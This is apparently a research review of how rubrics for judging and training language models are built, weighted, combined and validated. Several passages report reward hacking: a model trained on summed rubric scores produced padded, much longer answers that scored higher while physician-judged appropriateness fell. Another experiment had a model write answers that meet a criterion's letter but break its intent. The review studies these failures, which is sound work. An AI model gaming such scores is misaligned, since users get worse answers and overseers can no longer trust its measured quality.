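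The last two rows of the table differ because a criterion can distinguish answers without affecting which one wins. For example, the two answers in a pair often differ in length, but the longer one may win only about half the time. When Roy and colleagues kept only criteria on which the winner usually scored higher, the effective dimensionality fell from 15 to 11. Judges given the new list predicted an average of 68.6% of choices correctly across four datasets, compared with 65.0% before.

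These accuracies also give a designer little basis for choosing how many dimensions to use. Inverse Constitutional AI produced fewer than three principles per dataset on average, and judges using them predicted 67.5% of choices. AutoRule produced about 26 rules, and judges using those predicted 68.2%. Some of the accuracy also comes from how the judge would rate the answers without any criteria. With the smallest of the three judges, PReMISE's improved list did worse than no rubric.

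UltraFeedback is poorly suited to finding out what people value, because its ratings came from GPT-4, which was instructed to rate four named aspects. In a separate test, Roy and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores on the original PReMISE criteria. It predicted 80% of the choices in UltraFeedback, but only 58% to 67% in three datasets of human choices. Human choices are noisier, which may explain much of the gap. The criteria may also be better at explaining another language model's preferences than people's, because a language model proposed and scored them.

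Nor does a criterion that predicts choices necessarily measure what its name suggests. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. On average, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded against PReMISE's original criteria, and 36.0% after a model had rewritten the criteria to close loopholes. (These rates are probably somewhat too high, since human annotators confirmed only about 73% of the violations that the checking model reported.)

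### Reasons that raters learned to give

Deriving dimensions from data is circular if the raters learned those dimensions before making their choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first scored two answers on HelpSteer's five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and explained why. A language model later checked 6,618 of the explanations for 24 other factors, including how truthful, relevant or polite the answers were. It found factors close to the five attributes in 90.1% of the explanations and stylistic factors in 5.9%.

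This is weaker support for the five attributes than it looks, because the annotators had just scored them and had written instructions to put following the prompt first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Wang and colleagues take the low figure for style as a sign that their guidance worked. If it did, the explanations show that annotators can follow guidance, but they are poor evidence of what the annotators would have valued without it.

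Complexity also fits this account, because the model found it in only 8% of the annotators' explanations and it was missing from the list of priorities. The gap between 90.1% and 5.9% also depends on how the researchers sorted the factors. They counted "well written" and "concise" as close to the HelpSteer attributes, and reserved "stylistic" for qualities such as friendliness, humor and persuasiveness.

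An annotator's explanation may also differ from the real cause of the choice. For example, an annotator impressed by an answer's length may sincerely call it more complete. The explanations from Diederich's readers are more reliable in one respect, because those readers graded without a list of attributes to repeat.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) counted keywords in annotators' explanations for a larger dataset of about 40,000 pairs. Words linked to coherence appeared in 49.5% of explanations, correctness in 49.4%, verbosity in 31.2%, helpfulness in 16.5% and complexity in 9.2%. The guidelines again influenced the explanations. Annotators of programming answers were told to check for sufficient comments in the code, and 38.0% of their explanations contained a verbosity word, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference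 to those instructions.

The verbosity figure is still the most interesting, because the guidelines said that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the choice. Verbosity keywords appeared in nearly a third of the explanations, which could mean that length influenced annotators anyway. But those keywords include "detailed" and "comprehensive", which an annotator might use to praise an answer's content.

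The counts also differ widely between the two papers. The 2025 paper searched the explanations from HelpSteer2-Preference for the same keywords and found coherence words in 66.5% of them, whereas the original paper had reported 3.5%. For verbosity, the figures were 46.5% and 4.0%. Both papers describe the same annotation project, so these differences can't reflect a change in what annotators valued. Comparing counts within one paper's table is safer than comparing them between the two papers.

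### Rubrics that models write themselves

A model can also write criteria from the prompt alone, without any judgments to explain. Developers need this if they want a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen for their difficulty from existing preference datasets. In many pairs, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers.

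For 100 of the pairs, two people and the language model Gemini each used both the experts' rubrics and rubrics that Gemini had written. The table gives the share of pairs in which they picked the answer that the original dataset marked as better:

| Rater | Human-written rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the rubric shifted accuracy by about 30 points for both kinds of rater, while changing the rater shifted it by less than 10, so the problem was mostly in the criteria. The test didn't have people judge without a rubric, so it can't show whether the generated rubrics made their judgments worse. Since the pairs were unusually difficult, the 61% figure doesn't indicate accuracy on ordinary ones.

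Some generated rubrics rewarded the wrong answer. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to point out the missing information and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate. On safety prompts, judges using generated rubrics often did worse than chance, because the criteria rewarded compliance with requests that a good answer would refuse.

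More computation didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it wrote 32 rubrics instead of 4. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. The gap was therefore not confined to weak models, though stronger ones have appeared since and may write better rubrics.

Generated criteria can look much better when they are judged against a fixed list of dimensions. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models wrote criteria for four existing datasets, using a framework called GER-Eval. The share of the models' criteria that matched one of a dataset's own dimensions ranged from 20% to 100%. It was often 100% for HelpSteer2 and generally lower for the news summaries in SummEval.

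A high match is weaker evidence than it seems, because names such as coherence and fluency appear throughout published research and a model may be repeating a familiar list instead of discovering what matters in the task. Siro and colleagues found that models applied their own criteria fairly consistently but agreed less with one another, especially on tasks that required factual knowledge. A model that is consistent may only be repeating the same mistakes.

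Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, made the harder comparison, between model-written criteria and those that physicians wrote for individual HealthBench conversations. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, missed 56% of the physicians' criteria when given only the conversation, and about the same share of its own criteria matched none of theirs. An unmatched criterion may still be a good one, since the model may include something that a physician forgot. But scores from the two sets of rubrics correlated at only 0.43.

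One conversation came from a woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgical unit. The model's rubric included urgent transfer and a few warning signs but left out much of what the physicians wanted, such as working with the staff at the post while waiting for transport. It also assigned −5 points to the criterion "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". Because the scoring rule adds the points for every criterion an answer meets, a careful answer that met this one would lose five points. Errors like this may help explain why the generated rubrics gave physician-written answers an average score just below zero, compared with 0.37 from the physicians' rubrics.

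When Dhole and Agichtein gave the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions, the share of missed criteria fell to 41% and the correlation rose to 0.55. This improvement came from showing the model more of what experts had already chosen. Overlap between criteria also increased, a problem that researchers have tried to control by recursively splitting and filtering criteria.

### What raters reward and what they should reward

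Preferences can show that a quality matters to raters only if the answers differ in it and the raters notice. Nearly all the answers in HelpSteer2 were coherent, for example, so choices between them reveal little about the value of coherence. If raters overlook a convincing factual error, it won't count against the answer. A larger dataset from the same models and raters won't fix either problem, and criteria that nobody thinks to list may stay missing.

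Induction can still find things designers would miss, including preferences they would rather not reproduce. Overall judgments have biases, and a method that explains the judgments accurately will turn those biases into criteria. Movva and colleagues found that users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. A rubric built only to predict these votes would penalize refusals.

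Roy and colleagues therefore don't apply their method to rubrics for goals that should override preferences, such as minimum standards of safety. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on harmful examples in the Arena data, and a model trained on the corrected data became much safer without losing general ability. Their method found the pattern in the votes, but they reversed the labels because of a judgment about harm that the voters hadn't made.

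## When may separate scores be added up?

A rubric designer may add up scores if a gain on one criterion is worth the same whatever the answer's other scores are. This condition comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people choose between options when they have several goals. A typical problem, from von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), is comparing cars on cost, comfort, prestige and performance. Analysts call these scales attributes, and they correspond to a rubric's dimensions or criteria.

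### Five requirements for a set of criteria

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) sets out five requirements for a set of attributes. The 32-item rubric for the person in pain after a car accident is a good one to test against them, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes the larger set of medical rubrics it belongs to.

- Complete: the attributes cover everything that matters to the decision. The medical rubrics fail this test. They have no criterion against recommending an unnecessary high-risk test, or against burying urgent advice under material nobody asked for.
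- Operational: people can actually use the attributes. The accident rubric does well here, since a judge can easily check whether an answer lists warning signs. However, *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) adds that attributes should be direct, and a list of warning signs is only indirect evidence that the reader will get help in time.
- Decomposable: people can evaluate the parts separately. The accident rubric gives 10 points for warning signs in any answer. But they matter much more in an answer that recommends rest at home than in one that has already sent the person to an emergency department.
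- Nonredundant: no concern counts twice. In the medical rubrics, 11.3% of the criteria are duplicates.
- Minimal: the set is as small as it can be. The medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each, which a language model could sort under two to five headings, so they probably fail this too.

The requirements conflict, because adding a criterion for buried advice would make the rubric more complete but also longer. Decomposability matters most for adding up scores, and it can be defined precisely.

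### What a weighted sum assumes

Decision analysts call a weighted sum an additive value function:

$$v(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(x_i)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's level on criterion *i*, *v<sub>i</sub>* converts that level into a value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the criterion's weight. Each criterion has its own term, so the answer's levels on the other criteria can't change what that criterion contributes.

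Separate scores may be added up only if people's preferences have an additive structure. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls two attributes preferentially independent of the others if preferences between combinations of the two don't depend on the levels of the rest. For example, a reader who would give up some detail for a clearer explanation must be willing to make the same trade whether the answer is right or wrong. With three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if every group of attributes is independent of the rest in this way and the scales meet some technical conditions.

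An analyst can test for independence by asking people about their preferences. Keeney did so with a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital and had to balance running short against letting blood go out of date. Before choosing a formula, he checked that her attitude to risk on each attribute didn't depend on the level of the other. A rubric designer could ask raters similar questions.

Two yes-or-no criteria, correct and clear, are enough to break the condition. Suppose someone asks how often they can safely take a painkiller, and the four possible kinds of answer have these values to them:

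| | Unclear | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Correct | 60 | 100 |

Clarity makes the correct answer better and the wrong answer worse, because the person can follow a clear answer. If the wrong answer were muddled, they might go back to the packet.

A weighted sum cannot represent a preference for clarity in correct answers and against it in wrong ones, because it gives clarity a single weight. A positive weight ranks the clear wrong answer above the unclear wrong one, a negative weight ranks the unclear correct answer above the clear correct one, and a weight of zero treats each pair as equal. These preferences also violate a condition that *A negotiating protocol for group decision support systems* (2021) calls coherence, which requires that an option better on one criterion and equal on all the others be better overall.

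Estimating clarity's weight from data would not solve the problem, because the estimate would average clarity's effect over correct and wrong answers. Suppose clarity adds 40 points to a correct answer and subtracts 10 from a wrong one, and both are equally likely to be clear. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, clarity adds 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 10 = 35 points on average. If only 20% are correct, it adds 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0. A weight fitted to one model's answers would therefore be wrong for a more accurate model, and any positive weight would still reward clarity in wrong answers.

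One remedy is to add a term that counts only when an answer is both correct and clear. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *l* be 1 if it is clear and 0 otherwise. The formula 10 + 50*c* − 10*l* + 50*cl* then reproduces the table exactly.

Keeney describes a standard formula for milder cases, the multiplicative utility function. If clarity is nearly useless in a wrong answer but never harmful, the function might be 0.6*c* + 0.05*l* + 0.35*cl*, so clarity adds 0.05 to a wrong answer and 0.40 to a correct one. The function takes no more questions to set up than a sum does, and it becomes a sum when the separate weights add up to 1, because the last term disappears. But it can't represent the painkiller example, because it assumes that more of each quality is always better.

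### What a weight means

Each *v<sub>i</sub>* runs from 0 to 1, so its weight is how much it is worth to move from the worst level present to the best. Decision analysts call this a swing weight. They ask a person to imagine an option at the worst level on every attribute and choose the attribute he or she would most like to raise to its best level. The person gives that swing 100 points and rates the others relative to it.

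A criterion's importance is undefined until someone states the range of values being compared. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) gives the example of a business comparing offices on commute, size, cost and access to a gym. Cost should have almost no weight if all the rents are within ten euros of each other, but a lot if they differ by thousands, even though the business cares about money just as much in both cases.

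The same thing happens with scores from 0 to 4. Suppose a developer gives correctness a weight of 3 and coherence a weight of 1. If correctness scores run from 0 to 4 but coherence scores only from 3 to 4, correctness can move the total by 12 points and coherence by 1. If the developer then rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the weights, one original point of correctness adds 0.75 to the total, while one original point of coherence adds 1 despite its smaller weight.

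For a yes-or-no criterion, the swing is the change from unmet to met. The accident rubric gives 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for saying that the pain followed a car accident. Repeating what the user has just said is therefore worth four fifths as much as listing the warning signs. Someone might consider both criteria important without accepting that ratio.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, checked the weights in 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. The check belongs to RIFT, their taxonomy of nine ways in which a rubric can fail. It uses the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. A panel of *N* people votes on whether each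 criterion is essential, and the ratio for a criterion with *n<sub>e</sub>* votes is

$$\text{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}$$

With five panelists, a criterion gets 1 if all of them call it essential, 0.2 if three do and −1 if none do. Aich and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the weights and these ratios. It was slightly positive on average, at 0.195. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that they could score it was negative, meaning that criteria with fewer votes tended to carry more weight. (In the other 12, every criterion had the same ratio, so there was no order to compare.)

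The voters in Aich and colleagues' study were simulated, although the paper calls them "an expert panel" and, in one place, "the real N=5 panel". For each task, GPT-5.5 used the task's instructions to generate five one-line personas, such as an interventional cardiologist and a clinical documentation auditor, and these personas cast the votes. The result therefore shows that some experts' weights disagree with one model's output, not that the experts are wrong. A vote on whether a criterion is essential also leaves out the range, and with only five votes per criterion, a short rubric could easily get a slightly negative correlation by chance.

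Aich and colleagues also made a measurement that depends less on the exact order of the votes. They took the criteria that most of the panel called essential and calculated how much of the score an answer could keep after failing the one worth the fewest points. The average was 95%.

### What a model learns from a sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the effect of training a model on a sum with this much compensation. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical prompts, with the weighted sum of a model judge's verdicts as its reward. After 300 training steps, a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the model's answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, and published results usually report this score. Appropriateness is the score on consensus criteria that physicians wrote and the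 training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers also became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

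*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the way the summed score rewards criteria. A model may earn as much for a reminder to drink water as for judging how urgent a case is, though the reminder is much easier to produce. Training therefore favors the criteria that are easiest to meet.

This incentive was visible before any training. The researchers made small changes to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each change affected the reward, in points out of 100:

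| Change to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the separate scores were added up, an answer could lose its key advice, gain one medical term and end up with a higher total. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward about as much as deleting the advice did.

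The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. The model then rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that fails the answer, such as delaying urgent care. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets everything in that group. The "grouped" version uses the same groups but keeps the original criteria word for word.

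When criteria are grouped so that they earn credit only if all are met, meeting even an easy one adds little unless the others are likely to be met too. Suppose three equal criteria carry 30% of the total weight. In a sum, meeting one of them always adds 0.10. In a group, it adds on average 0.30 times the probability that the other two are also met. If each of those is met with an independent probability of 0.9, the average gain is 0.24, but if the probability is 0.2, the average gain is only 0.01.

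| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from the same list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
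| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness stayed at about 25. A critical failure loses more points under larger weights, but a model can still make up for it with enough easy points. Shorter answers barely helped either.

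Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. ProRubric recovered 10.8, which still left the model far less appropriate than before training. ProRubric adds scores across groups, so extra material still earns points, and answers from the model trained with it averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. A version with partial credit for each group did about as well as the all-or-nothing one, so strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

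Part of the damage probably came from a criterion that the rubrics had left out, rather than from the way the scores were combined. Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did. It required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The researchers don't count this as a fix, because the new criterion covers almost exactly what the physicians' criteria check.

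The direction of the fall is better established than its size. The score fell by 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but by only 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training. With GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, it fell from 33.7 to 14.4. No physician graded these answers, but in a separate test DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians agreed with one another.

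Training on summed scores lowered the score on four general criteria for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In dialogue, most of the drop came from a criterion against unhelpful or repeated material, and two judges comparing whole answers without a rubric still preferred the trained model.

The incentives explain part of this pattern. Naming an item earned 7.3 points in medicine but no detectable reward in science, where a criterion might require deriving a threshold energy from a physical law. But rubrics in all four domains rewarded relevant material that nobody had requested, so the researchers can't say why writing improved. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the rest, so it is hard to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's design.

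### Gates, outranking and prerequisites

A gate, or veto, prevents high scores on other criteria from making up for failure on an essential one. An answer that fails the essential criterion gets zero, or loses credit for whatever depends on that criterion. With a gate, an answer to the painkiller question could earn points for clarity only if it is correct.

With all-or-nothing scoring, a single wrong verdict can wipe out a good answer's score. If a judge recognizes a met criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that meets ten gated criteria passes all ten only 60% of the time. All-or-nothing scores also distinguish less between answers during training. When each rubric in the medical study was merged into a single pass-or-fail description, all the answers in a set for the same prompt received the same reward about two thirds of the time, so the model couldn't learn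 which of them were better.

Another drawback of merging criteria is that a failed group doesn't show which requirement the answer missed. Aich and colleagues treat combining several requirements in one criterion as a defect for a similar reason, whereas ProRubric does it on purpose. A developer could keep separate criteria for diagnosis and use groups only for the reward.

Outranking methods, which the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, compare options in pairs instead of computing a total score. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that carry enough of the total weight and is not so much worse on any criterion that it triggers a veto.

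Suppose answer C earns all of the accident rubric's 233 points except the 59 for recognizing the emergency, while answer D earns those 59 but only half of the rest. C has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.63. In an outranking method, one answer might outrank another only if it is at least as good on criteria that carry 70% of the weight. C meets that threshold, with 174 of the 233 points, but a veto on missing the emergency keeps it from outranking D. D is at least as good as C on only 146 points, or 63%, so neither answer outranks the other.

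That result may be justified, but it isn't much use for training, which needs a number for each answer. Lowering the threshold to 60% would put D ahead, so the outcome depends on the threshold the designer chooses. Outranking can also produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Another approach still adds up the scores but uses a graph of prerequisites to reduce the credit for criteria whose conditions aren't met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false credit propagation" for rewards or penalties that count when the condition that justifies them is absent. For example, an answer might earn points for using evidence although its facts are wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer when it gives no medical advice.

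In their method, GEAR, a language model draws arrows between a rubric's criteria before training. The arrows run from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. A judge estimates the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that the answer meets each criterion, and the method adjusts this to

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\left(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

The product covers the prerequisites *j* of criterion *i*, and *λ* is the share of credit that is kept if a prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set *λ* at 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies. If clarity strongly depends on correctness, a perfectly clear answer with a 10% chance of being correct keeps 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of its credit for clarity, while one with a 90% chance keeps 92%.

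Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different reward formulas and averaged its scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The average was 66.4 with a plain sum, 64.0 with strict gates on the same graph, and 72.6 with GEAR. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the GEAR-trained model's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. Writing the conditions into the text of the criteria and then using a plain sum raised the average to 69.9, so more than half of the improvement didn't need the GEAR formula.

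The strict gates did worse than a sum here, while all-or-nothing groups did better than a sum in the medical experiment. This may be because strict gates combine separate verdicts, so if the judge wrongly fails one criterion, every criterion that depends on it also loses credit. With grouped rubrics, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole group.

GEAR also depends on the quality of its graphs. Two people checked 180 of the arrows and found 91.7% valid, but they didn't look for missing ones. Because a failed prerequisite can only reduce the credit for a quality, the method can't by itself represent a quality that becomes harmful when the prerequisite fails. It could remove most of the credit for clarity from the wrong answer about painkillers, but the clear version would still score slightly higher than the unclear one. The designer would have to add a separate penalty for answers that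 are clear and wrong.

### The case for adding anyway

Sums can work well even when their assumptions are false. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared experts' overall predictions with weighted sums of the same kinds of information. In one study of students in the University of Oregon's psychology department, he standardized their test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous colleges, then added the three with equal weights. The total correlated at 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of the students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19, although that figure covers 23 of the 111 students.

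Equal weights also beat the average expert in the four other studies Dawes lists. In the Oregon study, they beat weights estimated from part of the data, which reached 0.38 on the remaining students. Estimated weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes recommends at least 15 to 20 cases per variable before relying on them.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical combination of the features did. For rubrics, this suggests having experts write the criteria and using a formula to combine the scores.

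The exact weights often matter little. If two qualities are uncorrelated, totals that give double weight to the first correlate at 0.80 with totals that give double weight to the second. If the qualities are positively correlated, the totals correlate even more strongly. The weights matter more when the qualities tend to conflict, as detail and conciseness may.

Adding scores can work even when the qualities interact. In one experiment, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and grayness. The true value was calculated by multiplying each pair of qualities and adding the three products, so each quality was worth more when the others were high. A plain sum with equal weights correlated at 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for people's estimates. Keeney likewise accepts that an additive function can be a good approximation when its assumptions don't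 hold exactly.

But Dawes requires higher values on each variable to predict better outcomes regardless of the other variables, and clarity in the painkiller example does not meet this condition. He also insists on standardizing the variables before adding them, because adding raw test scores to grade averages would be "nonsensical".

His sums also ranked students, patients and ellipses that already existed, whereas a model in training can learn to exploit a flaw in the score. One result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fits this explanation. The researchers trained the same small model to imitate answers that had each scored best out of six on a rubric. Its appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Picking the best of six answers gives much less opportunity to exploit a flaw in the score than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning,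 although the imitated answers may also have come from a stronger model, which could explain some of the gain.

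## Do the dimensions measure different things?

Scores for different dimensions of an answer often rise and fall together. This may be because raters confuse the dimensions, or because an answer that is good in one way is often good in others. In the best-known human data, some dimensions correlate strongly with ratings of overall quality and others hardly at all, while studies of model judges contradict one another. Most of these studies only correlate scores, which isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

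Nobody can observe a construct such as clarity directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking scores for such a construct against a network of predictions from a theory of it. A theory of clarity might predict that readers of high-scoring answers can explain the content afterwards, that shuffling the sentences lowers the score, and that changing a correct date to a wrong one does not affect it. If a prediction fails, either the score measures something else or the theory is wrong. Construct validity therefore has to be argued from many results and cannot be established by a single coefficient.

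Samuel Messick later described two main threats to construct validity. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) applies them to scoring guides. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a score leaves out part of the construct. For example, a clarity score that depends only on sentence length ignores whether the explanation comes in a sensible order. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when a score changes for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when bullet points alone raise a clarity score. The same problem occurs if an answer gets a higher clarity score merely because it is correct, which makes clarity and correctness look like one dimension.

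### Two qualities, two methods

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix to test whether measures capture different qualities. A researcher measures at least two qualities by at least two methods and compares all the correlations between the measurements. In the invented example below, people and a model each score the same answers for correctness and clarity. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

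| | Correctness, people | Clarity, people | Correctness, model | Clarity, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, people | (0.80) | | | |
| Clarity, people | 0.55 | (0.75) | | |
| Correctness, model | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.90) | |
| Clarity, model | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | (0.90) |

People's scores and the model's scores for the same quality should correlate, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. Here they do, at 0.60 for correctness and 0.50 for clarity. Discriminant validity requires these correlations to be higher than those between different qualities. They are higher than the correlations between correctness and clarity when people score one and the model scores the other (0.30 and 0.35). But the model's clarity scores correlate much more strongly with its own correctness scores (0.75) than with people's clarity scores (0.50).

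Correctness and clarity correlate at about 0.3 when different raters score them, but at 0.75 when the model scores both. More than half of the 0.75 therefore seems to come from the shared judge. A researcher with only the model's scores could not tell how much of the correlation came from using one judge.

The comparison works only if the two methods make different mistakes. Two model judges could show high convergent validity because they share the same errors, so a second model judge is a poor substitute for people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models from different companies and Jev, a cheaper classifier that returns only probabilities. On a sample of HelpSteer2 answers, these four judges agreed with one another at 0.66 but with the human labels at only 0.31, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. They also agreed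 with one another more than with people on the six other sets of graded ratings.

### When a high correlation is good news

Whether scores should correlate depends on how they relate to the construct. In a reflective measure, the items share a cause. Suppose a rater answers three questions about fluency: whether the text reads smoothly, whether it sounds natural, and whether any sentence needs a second reading. All three answers depend on how fluent the text is, so they should correlate. A question that doesn't correlate with the others probably measures something else.

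In a formative measure, the items together define what is being measured. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which researchers often calculate from income, education and occupation. Someone who takes a pay cut loses status without becoming less educated. A rubric that defines a good medical answer as accurate, complete and considerate is also formative. Accurate answers aren't necessarily considerate, and removing accuracy from the list would change what the total score measures.

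A correlation of 0.9 is desirable between two questions about fluency, but between accuracy and consideration it may mean that the scores don't measure different things. Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that high correlations between items support validity only if the theory of the construct calls for them, and that high correlations can even lower validity. A low correlation is weak evidence by itself that two dimensions differ, since random scores don't correlate either.

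Researchers sometimes use both standards for the same rubric. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) developed 16 dimensions for judging AI tutors' feedback to students and concluded that their rubric is formative rather than reflective. But they also cite correlations of 0.36 to 0.68 between five of the content dimensions and the rest of the content score as evidence of convergent validity. Clarity's correlation was only 0.10, and they kept the dimension because nearly all the feedback was clear and students need clear feedback. That is a good reason if the rubric is formative, but then the higher correlations don't support the other five dimensions. No correlation could show that the rubric is wrong if only the high ones count as evidence.

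### Halo, and an imitation of it

Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. He found that when raters judged the same men on intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability, the ratings correlated very highly and very evenly. In a passage that Humphry and Heldsinger quote, he concluded that raters formed a general impression of each man and tended "to color the judgments of the qualities by this general feeling". The evenness matters because real links between qualities should vary in strength, whereas a general impression pulls all the ratings in the same direction. Halo can also come from one noticeable quality, as when a confident style raises the score for correctness.

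If hard questions made some answers both wrong and muddled, accuracy and clarity scores would be correlated even if the rater distinguished perfectly between the two. A strong correlation alone therefore can't show a halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one dimension influences their scores on others.

The rubric itself can also produce a pattern that looks like halo. Humphry and Heldsinger studied a writing test that about 87,000 Western Australian students took each year. Trained raters scored each story on nine criteria, most of them from 0 to 7. The totals bunched around 9, 18 and 27, because many students got nearly all 1s, nearly all 2s or nearly all 3s. About 55% of students had at most two scores that differed from the rest.

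Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that raters' overall impressions were influencing their scores on every criterion. To test this, they had 27 raters score 632 pieces of writing, with each rater scoring only one criterion, so nine people contributed to each student's scores. The pattern persisted, and they concluded that general impressions weren't the main cause. The test rules out raters copying a score from one criterion to the next, but it doesn't fully rule out general impressions, because a rater who scores only vocabulary still reads the whole story and can be impressed by it.

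They then found that some descriptions overlapped. A story with a beginning and a complication scored 2 on one criterion, and a text with at least two connected ideas scored 2 on another. A story that meets the first description almost has to meet the second. Rewriting the overlapping descriptions reduced the pattern only modestly.

They argue that the main cause was the grid layout, which gave most criteria the same number of levels whether or not raters could see that many differences. Raters with too many levels to choose from may rely on an overall judgment or repeat a number. The testing program replaced the grid with criteria that had three to seven levels, depending on how many differences the designers could find in about 100 sample texts. The three peaks had appeared five years in a row, but they did not appear in any of the next three years.

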